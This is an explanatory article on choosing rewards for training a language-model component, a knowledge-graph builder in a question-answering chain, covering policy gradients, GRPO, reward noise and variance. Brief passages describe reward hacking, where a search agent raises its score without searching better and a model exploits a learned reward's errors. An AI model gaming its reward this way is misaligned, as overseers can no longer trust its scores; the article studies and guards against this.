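# Choosing the reward for training a language-model component: end-task scores or intermediate rewards

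## What is being trained, and what can it be rewarded for?

A language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is often one part of a larger system. In a typical question-answering service, one model turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine fetches documents, and another model reads them and writes the reply. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components. An error in one component can affect those that follow. In an example from *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), a model misreads a query, the search returns irrelevant material, and every later step works from bad inputs.

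One remedy is to train only the weak part. Here, a component is a language model that does one job inside a larger system and is the only part whose weights change. Training it by reinforcement learning requires a reward, a number that scores each of its outputs. An end-task reward is based on the system's final answer, while an intermediate reward is based on the component's own output or its direct effect, before anything scores the answer.

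### A graph builder in a question-answering chain

The running example is the system in *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Its first part is a graph builder, a language model that reads documents and writes a knowledge graph, which is a list of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose the question is "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" and the documents include one passage about the film and one about Steven Spielberg. A good builder would write the triples (Jaws, directed by, Steven Spielberg) and (Steven Spielberg, born in, Cincinnati).

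A retriever then uses the graph to find material for the question. In one version, it starts from the names in the question and collects the triples within a few links of them. In the other, it uses the graph as an index to find passages. It picks triples that resemble the question, spreads relevance scores along the graph's links, and returns the highest-scoring passages. Finally, a second language model, the answer writer, reads the question and the retrieved material and writes an answer. A scoring rule compares that answer with the reference, "Cincinnati".

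Training changes only the builder; the retriever and the answer writer are frozen. If the builder leaves out the link between *Jaws* and Spielberg, the mistake shows up two steps later, when the answer writer has to guess the birthplace because a retriever that started at *Jaws* never reached it.

### Why the error cannot flow back through the chain

Engineers normally train a neural network by backpropagation. Each layer is a smooth function of the layer before it, so the chain rule shows how a tiny change in any weight affects the final error. An optimiser then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error.

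The graph-building chain breaks this in two places. The builder emits discrete text, so a triple either contains the word "Cincinnati" or doesn't. The retriever then returns a short list of passages, and a tiny change in its scores either leaves the list unchanged or swaps one passage for another. For any given way of picking the words, the slope of the final score with respect to the builder's weights is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Tsang and colleagues describe the writing of triples as inherently non-differentiable for this reason, and Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, make the same point about calling a search engine.

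One way around the problem is to collect good graphs and train the builder to imitate them, but usually nobody knows what a good graph looks like for this particular retriever and answer writer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of supervised training for query rewriters in *s3*, saying that it takes a lot of annotation and often optimises imitation instead of task performance. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each graph the builder writes. The rest of the chain runs as far as needed to produce that score, and training makes high-scoring graphs more likely. The steps between the graph and the score don't have to be differentiable.

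### The possible rewards, from nearest to farthest

Once the builder has written a graph, the most immediate thing to score is its format, such as whether the list of triples parses as valid JSON. A few lines of code can check this without labelled data. In some systems, later steps depend on the format. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* that a model that puts its search query outside the expected tags never triggers the search engine.

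The reward can also measure the quality of the output itself. *Agents-K1* (2026) describes a model that extracts entities and relations from text. Its reward ranges from 0 to 1, with up to 0.3 for format and up to 0.7 for how well the extracted items match a labelled reference list. Where no reference list exists, another language model can compare the triples with the source text. Tsang and colleagues evaluated their finished graphs this way, but they did not use the measure as the reward because a graph can be accurate and complete and still be hard to search. They argue that exhaustive extraction often produces a noisy, fragmented graph in which useful links are hard to find.

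The next reward requires the retriever to run. Passage recall is the share of the passages needed for an answer that the retriever returned:

passage recall = needed passages retrieved / needed passages

The *Jaws* question needs two passages, so a graph that leads the retriever only to the film's page earns 0.5. This reward requires someone to have marked which passages each question needs. Tsang and colleagues used it for the version of their system in which the graph is an index. During training, their retriever drew on a pool of 15 documents per question and returned exactly as many passages as the question needed, so every wrong passage took the place of a right one.

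Passage recall makes little sense when the retriever returns triples, so for that version Tsang and colleagues rewarded deducibility. They gave another language model, the judge, the question, the reference answer and the graph, and had it decide whether the answer could be deduced from the retrieved triples. The reward is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. In the *Jaws* example, the reward should be 1 only if both triples were retrieved. The phrasing of an answer doesn't affect the reward, because the judge is given the reference answer and no model has to generate one. This method requires an extra model call for every sampled graph, and the reward is only as reliable as the judge.

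The score of the final answer is the reward farthest from the builder. It measures what the user cares about and requires only a reference answer, with no marked passages. It is also affected by the two frozen parts that come between the builder and the score.

That last score is the end-task reward, and the others are all intermediate rewards. Papers on the subject don't all use these terms. Wu and colleagues use "local" and "global" rewards to make much the same distinction. Tsang and colleagues call their method end-to-end and their two rewards task-aware, but both rewards count as intermediate because neither depends on the answer writer's output.

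### Exact match and token F1

Two rules for scoring a short answer go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark for reading comprehension. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is all or nothing:

exact match = 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, otherwise 0

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

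precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in both texts. If a question has several acceptable answers, the scorer compares the prediction with each and keeps the highest score.

If the answer writer replies "Cincinnati, Ohio, USA" and the reference is "Cincinnati", exact match is 0. One of the answer's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The reference's only word is in the answer, so recall is 1, and F1 comes to 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) accordingly places exact match at the sparse end of a scale of reward density, where an attempt earns nothing unless it is exactly right, and F1 further towards the dense end. (The agreement score in *Agents-K1* is also an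 F1, computed over whole entities or triples instead of words.)

### From a reward to a weight update

The final score jumps about as the text changes, but the probability that the builder gives to any particular graph varies smoothly with its weights. The average reward over many sampled graphs is therefore smooth as well, and one can estimate its slope from samples. That estimate is the policy gradient, "policy" being the usual word for the model in training:

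∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt (the documents), y is an output sampled from the model (a graph), π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that output, and R is its reward. J is the average reward, E stands for an average over samples, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Each training step samples a graph, scores it, and shifts the weights to make that graph more likely, in proportion to its score. The retriever, the judge and the answer writer affect the update only through the number R, so the method doesn't need to differentiate them and can be used on a chain that backpropagation can't pass through.

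In this raw form, the method is inefficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, it never pushes an output's probability down. A graph that scores 0.5 is made more likely even on a question where the builder usually scores 0.8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the resulting updates have high variance because each one depends on a small number of samples, whose results vary by chance.

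The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, a reference level for the prompt such as the average reward the model currently earns on it. The reward minus the baseline is usually called the advantage, as in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025). With a baseline of 0.8, the graph that scored 0.5 has an advantage of −0.3, and training now makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the particular output. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so subtracting the same amount from every output's reward has no net effect on average. A good baseline only reduces how much the updates vary from one batch of samples to the next.

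Methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and clips each update so that the model gains nothing by moving far from the version that produced the samples. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO keeps the clipping but samples several outputs for the same prompt, which together form a group, and compares them with each other:

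advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs, but this example uses four to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The builder writes four different graphs from the *Jaws* documents, and the reward is passage recall.

| Graph | Needed passages found | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| B | film only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
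| C | Spielberg only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | neither | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is 0.354. Dividing each graph's difference from the mean by 0.354 gives an advantage of 1.41 for graph A and −1.41 for graph D. (Statistical software often divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which would make these advantages ±1.22 and leave the pattern the same.) Training makes graph A more likely and graph D less likely. Graphs B and C each led the retriever to half of what it needed, which equals the group's average, so their advantages are zero and training favors neither raising nor lowering their probability.

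*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models. RLOO uses the average reward of the *other* outputs as each output's baseline and skips the division, so A and D would get +0.67 and −0.67.

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If graph A also contains a dozen useless triples, they gain probability along with the two useful ones. Working out which tokens deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. Tsang and colleagues consider this problem severe for graph building, where the model gets a single reward after generating a long series of triples.

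Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same four advantages as the group in the table, whether the builder's work or noise caused the small differences. A group with equal rewards produces no update. When choosing a reward, how it ranks and spaces several attempts at the same prompt therefore matters more than how high it is.

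### Upstream components and answer-writing models

The graph builder is an upstream component, meaning that frozen parts produce the final answer from its output. The searcher that Jiang and colleagues trained in *s3* is another. It writes queries, selects documents and decides when to stop, and a frozen model then answers from those documents.

An answer-writing model produces the final answer itself. The best-known example is Search-R1, a search agent by Jin and colleagues. A single model reasons, sends queries, reads the results and writes the answer, and the reward is exact match with the reference answer. Training applies only to the tokens the model wrote, including the answer, and skips the retrieved text.

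The answer "Cincinnati, Ohio, USA" gets an exact-match score of 0 when the reference answer is "Cincinnati". If the answer-writing model is being trained, this score can correct the extra words, because the weights being trained produced them. Sampled answers that say only "Cincinnati" score 1, the longer ones fall below the group's average, and after enough updates the model writes short answers. If the graph builder is being trained instead, its updates can correct the extra words only very indirectly, if at all, because a frozen answer writer adds them. The 0 then penalizes triples that may have been faultless.

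Rewarding the model that writes the answer also has a weakness when the aim is better search. The model's reward can rise because it gets better at using whatever it finds, or at phrasing answers, while its queries stay as poor as before. Jiang and colleagues object that Search-R1 uses one model for both searching and answering, which makes real improvements in retrieval hard to isolate. *QAgent* (2025) goes further and treats such gains as possible reward hacking, that is, raising the reward without doing the intended job better. It therefore trains its agent in two stages. In the first, the agent writes its own answers. In the second, a frozen model answers from the passages the agent retrieved, and the agent's reward comes from that answer. *QAgent* also loosens exact match in the second stage, arguing that the strict rule is inefficient with a frozen model that was not trained in the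 expected answer format. The scoring rule had to change once another model wrote the answer, even though the agent and its search task stayed the same, so Search-R1's success with exact match is weak evidence that exact match would train a graph builder.

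## Why is a final-answer score a noisy reward for an upstream component?

When two graphs built from the same documents get different rewards, training treats the higher-scoring graph as the better one. Reward noise is the part of that difference unrelated to how well the component did its job. The frozen parts that come after the component add a lot of this noise to a final-answer score. Researchers still use such scores. For example, *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a query rewriter with the F1 of the final answer.

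### The wording of the answer

Suppose the question is who directed the 1935 film *Anna Karenina*, and the reference answer is "Clarence Brown". The builder writes four graphs, and all four lead the retriever to the right passage. The answer writer names the right man each time, but in different words. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent on F1, defines it as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. "Clarence Leon Brown" shares two words with the reference, so its F1 is 4/5.

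| Answer | F1 | Advantage from F1 | Exact match | Advantage from exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarence Brown | 1.0 | +1.59 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Clarence Leon Brown | 0.8 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Brown | 0.67 | −0.86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| the American director Clarence Brown | 0.67 | −0.86 | 0 | −0.58 |

(The scorer drops "the" from the last answer, which leaves four words.)

The four graphs were equally useful, so the update should be zero. Passage recall would give that result, since every graph earns 1 and every advantage is zero. F1 and exact match both make the first graph more likely and the last two less likely because of words the builder didn't write. The F1 scores differ by at most a third of a point, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the largest advantage bigger than any in the *Jaws* group.

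Scoring by word overlap can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. "Clarence Darrow" is the wrong man but gets an F1 of 0.5. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" gets 0 against the reference "Poland", although the two mean the same thing in that context.

A wording habit that never changes does less damage under F1 than under exact match. If the answer writer always puts "American director" before the name, all the correct answers in a group lose the same amount of F1 and still score above the wrong ones. Under exact match, the same habit reduces every correct answer's score to 0, so a graph that led to the correct answer, Clarence Brown, gets no more reward than one that didn't.

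This happens a lot in practice. Jiang and colleagues ran the same retrieval method with three frozen answer writers and scored the answers in two ways. One was exact match. The other was a lenient measure that accepts an answer if it contains the reference, or if a language model decides that it does. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine:

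| Answer writer | Exact match | Lenient measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 18.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3% | 66.5% |

The three models score similarly on the lenient measure, but their exact-match scores differ by a factor of more than four. Claude 3 Haiku ranks last on exact match and first on the lenient measure. Its small lead on the lenient measure deserves little weight because it also did the judging. An exact-match reward in this system would depend more on how tersely the answer writer replies than on what the searcher found.

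### Why greedy decoding does not remove the noise

A language model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. With greedy decoding it always takes the most probable word, so the same input always gives the same answer and score. Scores can still be noisy across a group of graphs, because the graphs differ and each gives the answer writer a different input.

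Two graphs can contain the same facts in a different order. Given the first, the answer writer might assign "Clarence" a probability of 0.41 as the opening word and "The" a probability of 0.40. Given the second, those probabilities might be reversed. Greedy decoding picks the more probable word, so this tiny difference changes the first word, and every later word depends on the ones before it. The answer changes from "Clarence Brown" to "The American director Clarence Brown", and F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. Running the answer writer again reproduces the drop exactly, so one can't reduce the noise by averaging the scores of several answers to the same graph, as one could with random sampling.

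Tsang and colleagues gave this as a reason for not rewarding their graph builder with F1, which they call brittle even under deterministic decoding. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an immaterial change can affect answers by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct five passages, one of which contained the answer, and changing only their order. On a sample of 1,000 questions, reordering produced a wrong answer 50.8% of the time when the key passage stayed first, and 85.5% when it stayed fourth. Those rates describe how often reordering can do harm. A single random shuffle does much less harm on average, lowering accuracy by between 0.3 and 5.7 points in a separate test of seven methods on three datasets. However, flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other in an average, while each one changes an advantage in training.

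To find where the answers diverge, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer, for all 120 orders of the five passages, and grouped similar states into clusters. The answer decoded from one state in a cluster closely matched the answers from the others, with a score of about 84 out of 100 for one model and 88 for another. The order of the passages had therefore largely determined the answer before the model chose a word, which is why a stricter rule for choosing words doesn't help.

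If the component writes search queries, the retriever adds more noise. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that paraphrases of the same prompt can retrieve different documents. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tested twelve pipelines and found that performance differed significantly after slight changes to the query. The size of the effect depends on the questions. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) compared QwQ-32B's answers before and after changes to a question's grammar. On Natural Questions, the similarity between answers was 0.67 without retrieval and 0.39 with it, but on SQuAD it was about 0.6 either way.

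Some of this variation is a fair signal, because a rewriter whose wording retrieves worse passages should get a lower reward. The variation is noise only when the score changes even though the passages are equally good.

### Judge models as scorers

The usual way to handle differences in wording is to have a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. The lenient measure of Jiang and colleagues, which combines a text check with such a judge, matched human judgement on 96.4% of samples, compared with 15.8% for exact match. They also trained their searcher with different scoring rules as the reward. Average accuracy on general questions was 50.5% with exact match, 57.1% with the text check alone, 58.9% with the combined measure, and 59.6% with the judge alone, which costs more to run. All four are end-task rewards, so changing only the scoring rule made a difference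 of about nine points. The comparison favours the lenient rules somewhat, because the final evaluation also used the combined measure. Text checks can also accept wrong answers, since "not true" contains "true", so Jiang and colleagues removed all yes/no and true/false questions from the training set.

A judge doesn't have to be large. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters differed from that of one with 235 billion by 1.4% on average, mostly because the smaller judge rejected less obvious rewordings. Even a strong judge makes some errors. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and three human annotators sort answers into three classes, and the judge agreed with the humans on 90% to 93% of answers. Their reported rates of complete answers differed by only 1.44 points on average, which is good enough for ranking models.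 Training needs more accurate labels because it uses every one. If disagreements were random, about half of all groups of eight answers would contain at least one that a human would have labelled differently.

Judges deal with wording only. They can establish that an answer is right, but not whether the component had anything to do with it.

### Right answers from memory

The answer writer learned many facts in its own training, so it may reply "Cincinnati" whatever the graph contains. How often this happens depends on the questions. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku answered 76.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly without documents, by the lenient measure. Basic retrieval raised that to only 80.7%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, accuracy was 8.8% without documents and 14.0% with them. A searcher rewarded on TriviaQA would get most of its reward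 for questions the answer writer could answer without it.

If the answer writer always answers a question correctly without the evidence, the harm is limited, because every graph earns 1 and a group with equal rewards produces no update. If it does so only some of the time, the harm is greater, because rewards then vary between attempts for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They trained search agents on 9,000 questions, using a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The copy lacks 295,331 of the documents that the question sets list as supporting evidence, and 3,321 of the training questions depended on missing documents. An agent trained by the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, although one would expect every attempt to fail and the groups to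 tie at zero. For 831 of the 1,697, every attempt was correct, so the group tied at 1. The other 866 groups, nearly a tenth of the training set, were mixed and produced updates, so the agent may have been learning from lucky guesses. Three other training methods had 698, 859 and 890 mixed groups.

Another document in the corpus could state the same fact as a missing one, but the incomplete corpus clearly did harm. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, exact match rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four training methods. When they dropped the affected questions and trained on each corpus again, the gap between the two shrank to about a point or less. This shows that the missing documents caused the harm, but not how much of it came from noise, because adding the documents also made 3,321 nearly useless questions usable, and more training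 material would help even if the old groups had been free of noise.

These agents wrote their own answers, so the memory was that of the model being trained. For an upstream component, the memory belongs to the frozen answer writer, and training the component will not change it. One precaution is to discard every question that the answer writer can already answer with basic retrieval. Jiang and colleagues did this, which cut their training pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286.

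### Masking by the answer writer

Answering from memory is one of the ways an answer writer can obscure the quality of its input. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definite answer, using a language model that was right on 93% of a small hand-labelled set. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. They also got some questions wrong when the text was sufficient, and smaller models did so often.

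Memory does not explain all the correct answers from insufficient text. Joren and colleagues still found many after removing the questions that a model could answer with no text. The incomplete text presumably helped in those cases, and a component that supplied part of the evidence deserves some credit.

A made-up example shows how masking affects training. Suppose an answer writer is right 80% of the time when the graph is good and 45% of the time when it is poor. If we score one answer from each kind of graph as 1 or 0, the good graph scores higher 44% of the time (0.80 × 0.55), the poor one scores higher 9% of the time (0.20 × 0.45), and they tie the remaining 47%. A reward that checked the evidence directly would score the good graph higher every time. The final-answer score still favors the good graph on average, but it takes many more samples to detect the difference.

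Real systems show the same weakening. Tsang and colleagues evaluated a trained 3-billion-parameter graph builder on Natural Questions, using its graphs as an index to text passages. With one retriever, replacing the untrained builder with the trained one raised passage recall from 79.5% to 93.0%, but raised the F1 of the final answers only from 36.3 to 38.3. They attribute the modest F1 gains in this setting partly to the full passages, which can contain enough information for the answer writer to succeed even when retrieval is imperfect.

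Retrieval can improve while the final-answer score falls. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) varied how many pieces of text a system retrieved, using greedy decoding throughout. Going from two pieces to five raised the share of questions for which the system found the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%. Answer F1 peaked at 0.540 with three pieces, then fell to 0.426 with five. The answers came from flan-t5-base, a small, old model limited here to 512 tokens, and the longest prompts came close to that limit. A current model would probably handle the extra text better.

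Whether such a drop is noise depends on how the component will be used. If the system will always use this answer writer, the extra text does hurt its answers, and the reward should be lower. But if the answer writer will soon be replaced, training on F1 teaches the component to work around a weakness that is about to disappear.

### Rare correct answers

A final-answer score can also fail because it is almost always zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, a search agent with 0.8 billion parameters began training with an exact-match rate of 4.5% to 4.8%. Its attempts were scored in groups of five attempts at the same question. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 79% of groups would contain no correct answer and tie at zero. The true share was probably higher, because successes cluster on the easier questions.

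F1 gives different scores to many of these failed attempts. In the first 180 steps of each run, the agents trained on exact match did worse than those trained on F1 with all three random seeds, averaging 0.271 exact match on test questions against 0.305. Tied rewards are a plausible explanation, and the updates were smallest under exact match. But the experiment did not record the spread of rewards within groups, and larger groups might have worked as well as a denser reward.

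Exact match makes an upstream component's reward sparser by giving no credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched the reference exactly on only 5.8% of Natural Questions. At that rate, at least 74% of groups of five would receive no reward under exact match, even though most of those groups would contain correct answers.

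Switching to F1 would break many of those ties, but many of the new reward differences would come from wording that the component doesn't control.

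## When does variation in the reward help learning, and when does it hurt?

Theorists have proved that a language model learns very slowly when its likely outputs for a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. Yet engineers often find that training fails when they use a reward whose scores vary a lot, and they blame the variation. The theorems are about differences in reward between outputs, which are a different kind of variation from the kind that noise adds, so they are not a reason to choose a noisy final-answer score.

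### Why training stalls when rewards barely differ

The warning about too little variation goes back to Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They looked at one prompt at a time and asked how steeply the average reward can change as the weights change. They proved an upper limit:

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

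L is the output's length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores for each token. The standard deviation is over the current model's outputs for the prompt. If the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit shrinks by a factor of 100.

The formula doesn't include the average reward, so a model can get stuck while it is still doing badly. Suppose the graph builder from the *Jaws* example almost never writes the link between the film and Spielberg. Nearly every graph it samples leads the retriever to the film's page alone and earns a passage recall of 0.5. A graph with the link would earn 1, but the builder writes one so rarely that the standard deviation of the reward is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Training can only shift probability from worse outputs to better ones, and here the likely outputs all earn the same 0.5.

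In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, Razin and colleagues found a considerable number of prompts with poor rewards and almost no spread. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small and are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model's size. Neither raising the learning rate nor making the outputs more random solved the problem. A short round of imitation before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, imitating examples for 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. Imitating a few good examples makes good outputs likely enough to appear in the samples, so the rewards differ.

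### A perfectly accurate reward can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a point about choosing rewards. They define reward variance as the average squared distance of an output's reward from the mean for that prompt:

reward variance = E[ (R(x, y) − mean reward for x)² ]

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled independently. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward puts in the right order, regardless of the size of the gaps. A reward that gives three graphs 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 can therefore be perfectly accurate and have almost no variance.

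Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit grows in proportion to

(reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The limit applies to progress on the true goal as well as on the reward used for training. It works in one direction only: low variance guarantees slow learning, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The proof also assumes exact gradients, which real training has to estimate from a handful of samples.

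To test the idea, Razin and colleagues needed a "true" reward they could compute, so they used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. They compared it with six other rewards. Five were weaker reward models trained to imitate it, which differed in how many of their training examples came from the language model that the reward would later train. The sixth was the true reward with the gaps between outputs' scores shrunk but their order unchanged. They put all seven rewards on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained it with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

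| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of examples from the model | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranks every pair correctly, yet it improved the model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the true reward did worse than a learned imitation of it. Across the seven rewards, the improvement in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The highest correlation, 0.940, came from averaging variance with accuracy measured on both the model's own outputs and those of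 other models.

The experiment compared only seven rewards, and the negative figure for accuracy is due largely to its design, in which the two perfectly accurate rewards also had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues point out that other sets of rewards can show a different relationship. The learned rewards also lose their early advantage if training runs long enough, because true quality levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall as the model exploits the reward's mistakes.

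A second experiment shows that high variance isn't enough on its own. Of four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B gave the most spread-out scores for every language model tested. As the theory predicts, training on it produced the largest increase in the reward model's own scores, but this didn't carry over into higher true reward because those scores were inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, since variance depends on which outputs a language model is likely to write.

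All these rewards always give the same text the same score. Their errors are therefore consistent, and training moves towards whatever they overrate. A final-answer score has consistent errors too, but the frozen parts also add noise to it. Even under greedy decoding, where the score is technically fixed, a graph's lucky score is almost no evidence about similar graphs.

### Separating useful variance from noise

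Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as the output's true worth plus noise. If the noise has nothing to do with the worth, the two variances add up:

reward variance = useful variance + noise variance

Useful variance in the reward reflects real differences in how well the component did its job. When the reward is noisy, the limits that Razin and colleagues proved apply to each output's average score over many runs, so noise around that average doesn't help to meet them.

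In a made-up but plausible example, the graphs that a builder writes for one question differ in true worth with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the F1 scale. Answer wording, lucky guesses from memory and similar factors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The useful variance is therefore 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.09, so only 10% of the reward's variance is useful. The correlation between the reward and the true worth is the square root of that share, about 0.32.

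Now suppose the answer writer produces nine independent answers from each graph, and the reward is their average F1. Averaging divides the noise variance by nine and leaves the useful variance unchanged.

| | One answer per graph | Average of nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Useful variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Noise variance | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Total reward variance | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Useful share | 10% | 50% |
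| Correlation with true worth | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Chance that a good graph gets a positive advantage | 64% | 86% |

The last row follows a calculation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) of how often a judge's random errors flip the sign of a GRPO advantage. It assumes normally distributed noise, groups of eight, and a graph whose true worth is one standard deviation above its group's average. With one answer per graph, training lowers that graph's probability more than a third of the time. The sign is even less reliable for graphs closer to the average, as most are.

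Averaging cut the total variance to a fifth and made the reward much better, so anyone who relied on the theorem to pick the reward with the larger variance would have picked the wrong one. The theorists and the engineers can both be right, because learning stalls when there is too little useful variance, and a widely varying reward is unreliable when the variance comes from noise.

Averaging over nine answers gives the full reduction in noise only if their errors are independent, so repeating a greedy answer doesn't help. Getting independent errors would require sampling the words at random, shuffling the order of the retrieved passages, or using several answer writers. Even then, errors that all nine answers share stay in the average. For example, if the answer writer can recall Spielberg's birthplace without the graph, all nine answers will include it. Averaging also adds computation,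 because scoring a group of eight graphs now takes 72 answers.

In the plain policy gradient, independent noise like this makes progress slower and less steady, but it doesn't push training in a wrong direction on average because its effects cancel over enough samples. Taking more samples doesn't remove the effect of consistent errors.

### Tied groups and filters

A group is tied when all its outputs earn the same reward, so its rewards have no variance. Ties become common as the component improves, even under a good reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and independent attempts, a group of eight outputs is tied less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, about 43% of the time at 90%, and 66% at 95%.

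A group of attempts with tied rewards can still change the model, because many training set-ups include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and some add a bonus for varied output. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance and measured how much the reward contributed to the updates and how much the penalty and bonus did. The reward's contribution grew steadily with variance, while that of the penalty and bonus was the same in every bucket and so dominated where rewards barely differed. They argue that updates dominated by the penalty and bonus teach a model to reason in stock phrases that sound varied but hardly depend on the question.

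DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore discards groups whose responses all get the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. This is called dynamic sampling. On hard tasks, it can fail to find enough usable groups to fill a batch. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) used dynamic sampling to train models on logic puzzles and found that a batch often had very few groups with any difference in reward. They limited sampling to two rounds, then duplicated the usable examples to fill the batch.

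One could also create variation in a tied group by adding artificial outputs. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding outputs with a reward of 0 to a group whose outputs are all correct. Adding eight zeros to eight correct outputs gives each correct one an advantage of about 0.97, and adding more zeros raises it further. But all eight correct outputs still get the same advantage, which gives no information about which of them is better, and the larger advantages did not improve performance.

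Wang and colleagues filter more aggressively than DAPO. At each step they rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the top ones until these account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on four tasks, and the filter raised the model's average peak success rate from 67.6% to 74.5%. Nearly all the gain came from two grid games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice). They also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts, and results fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

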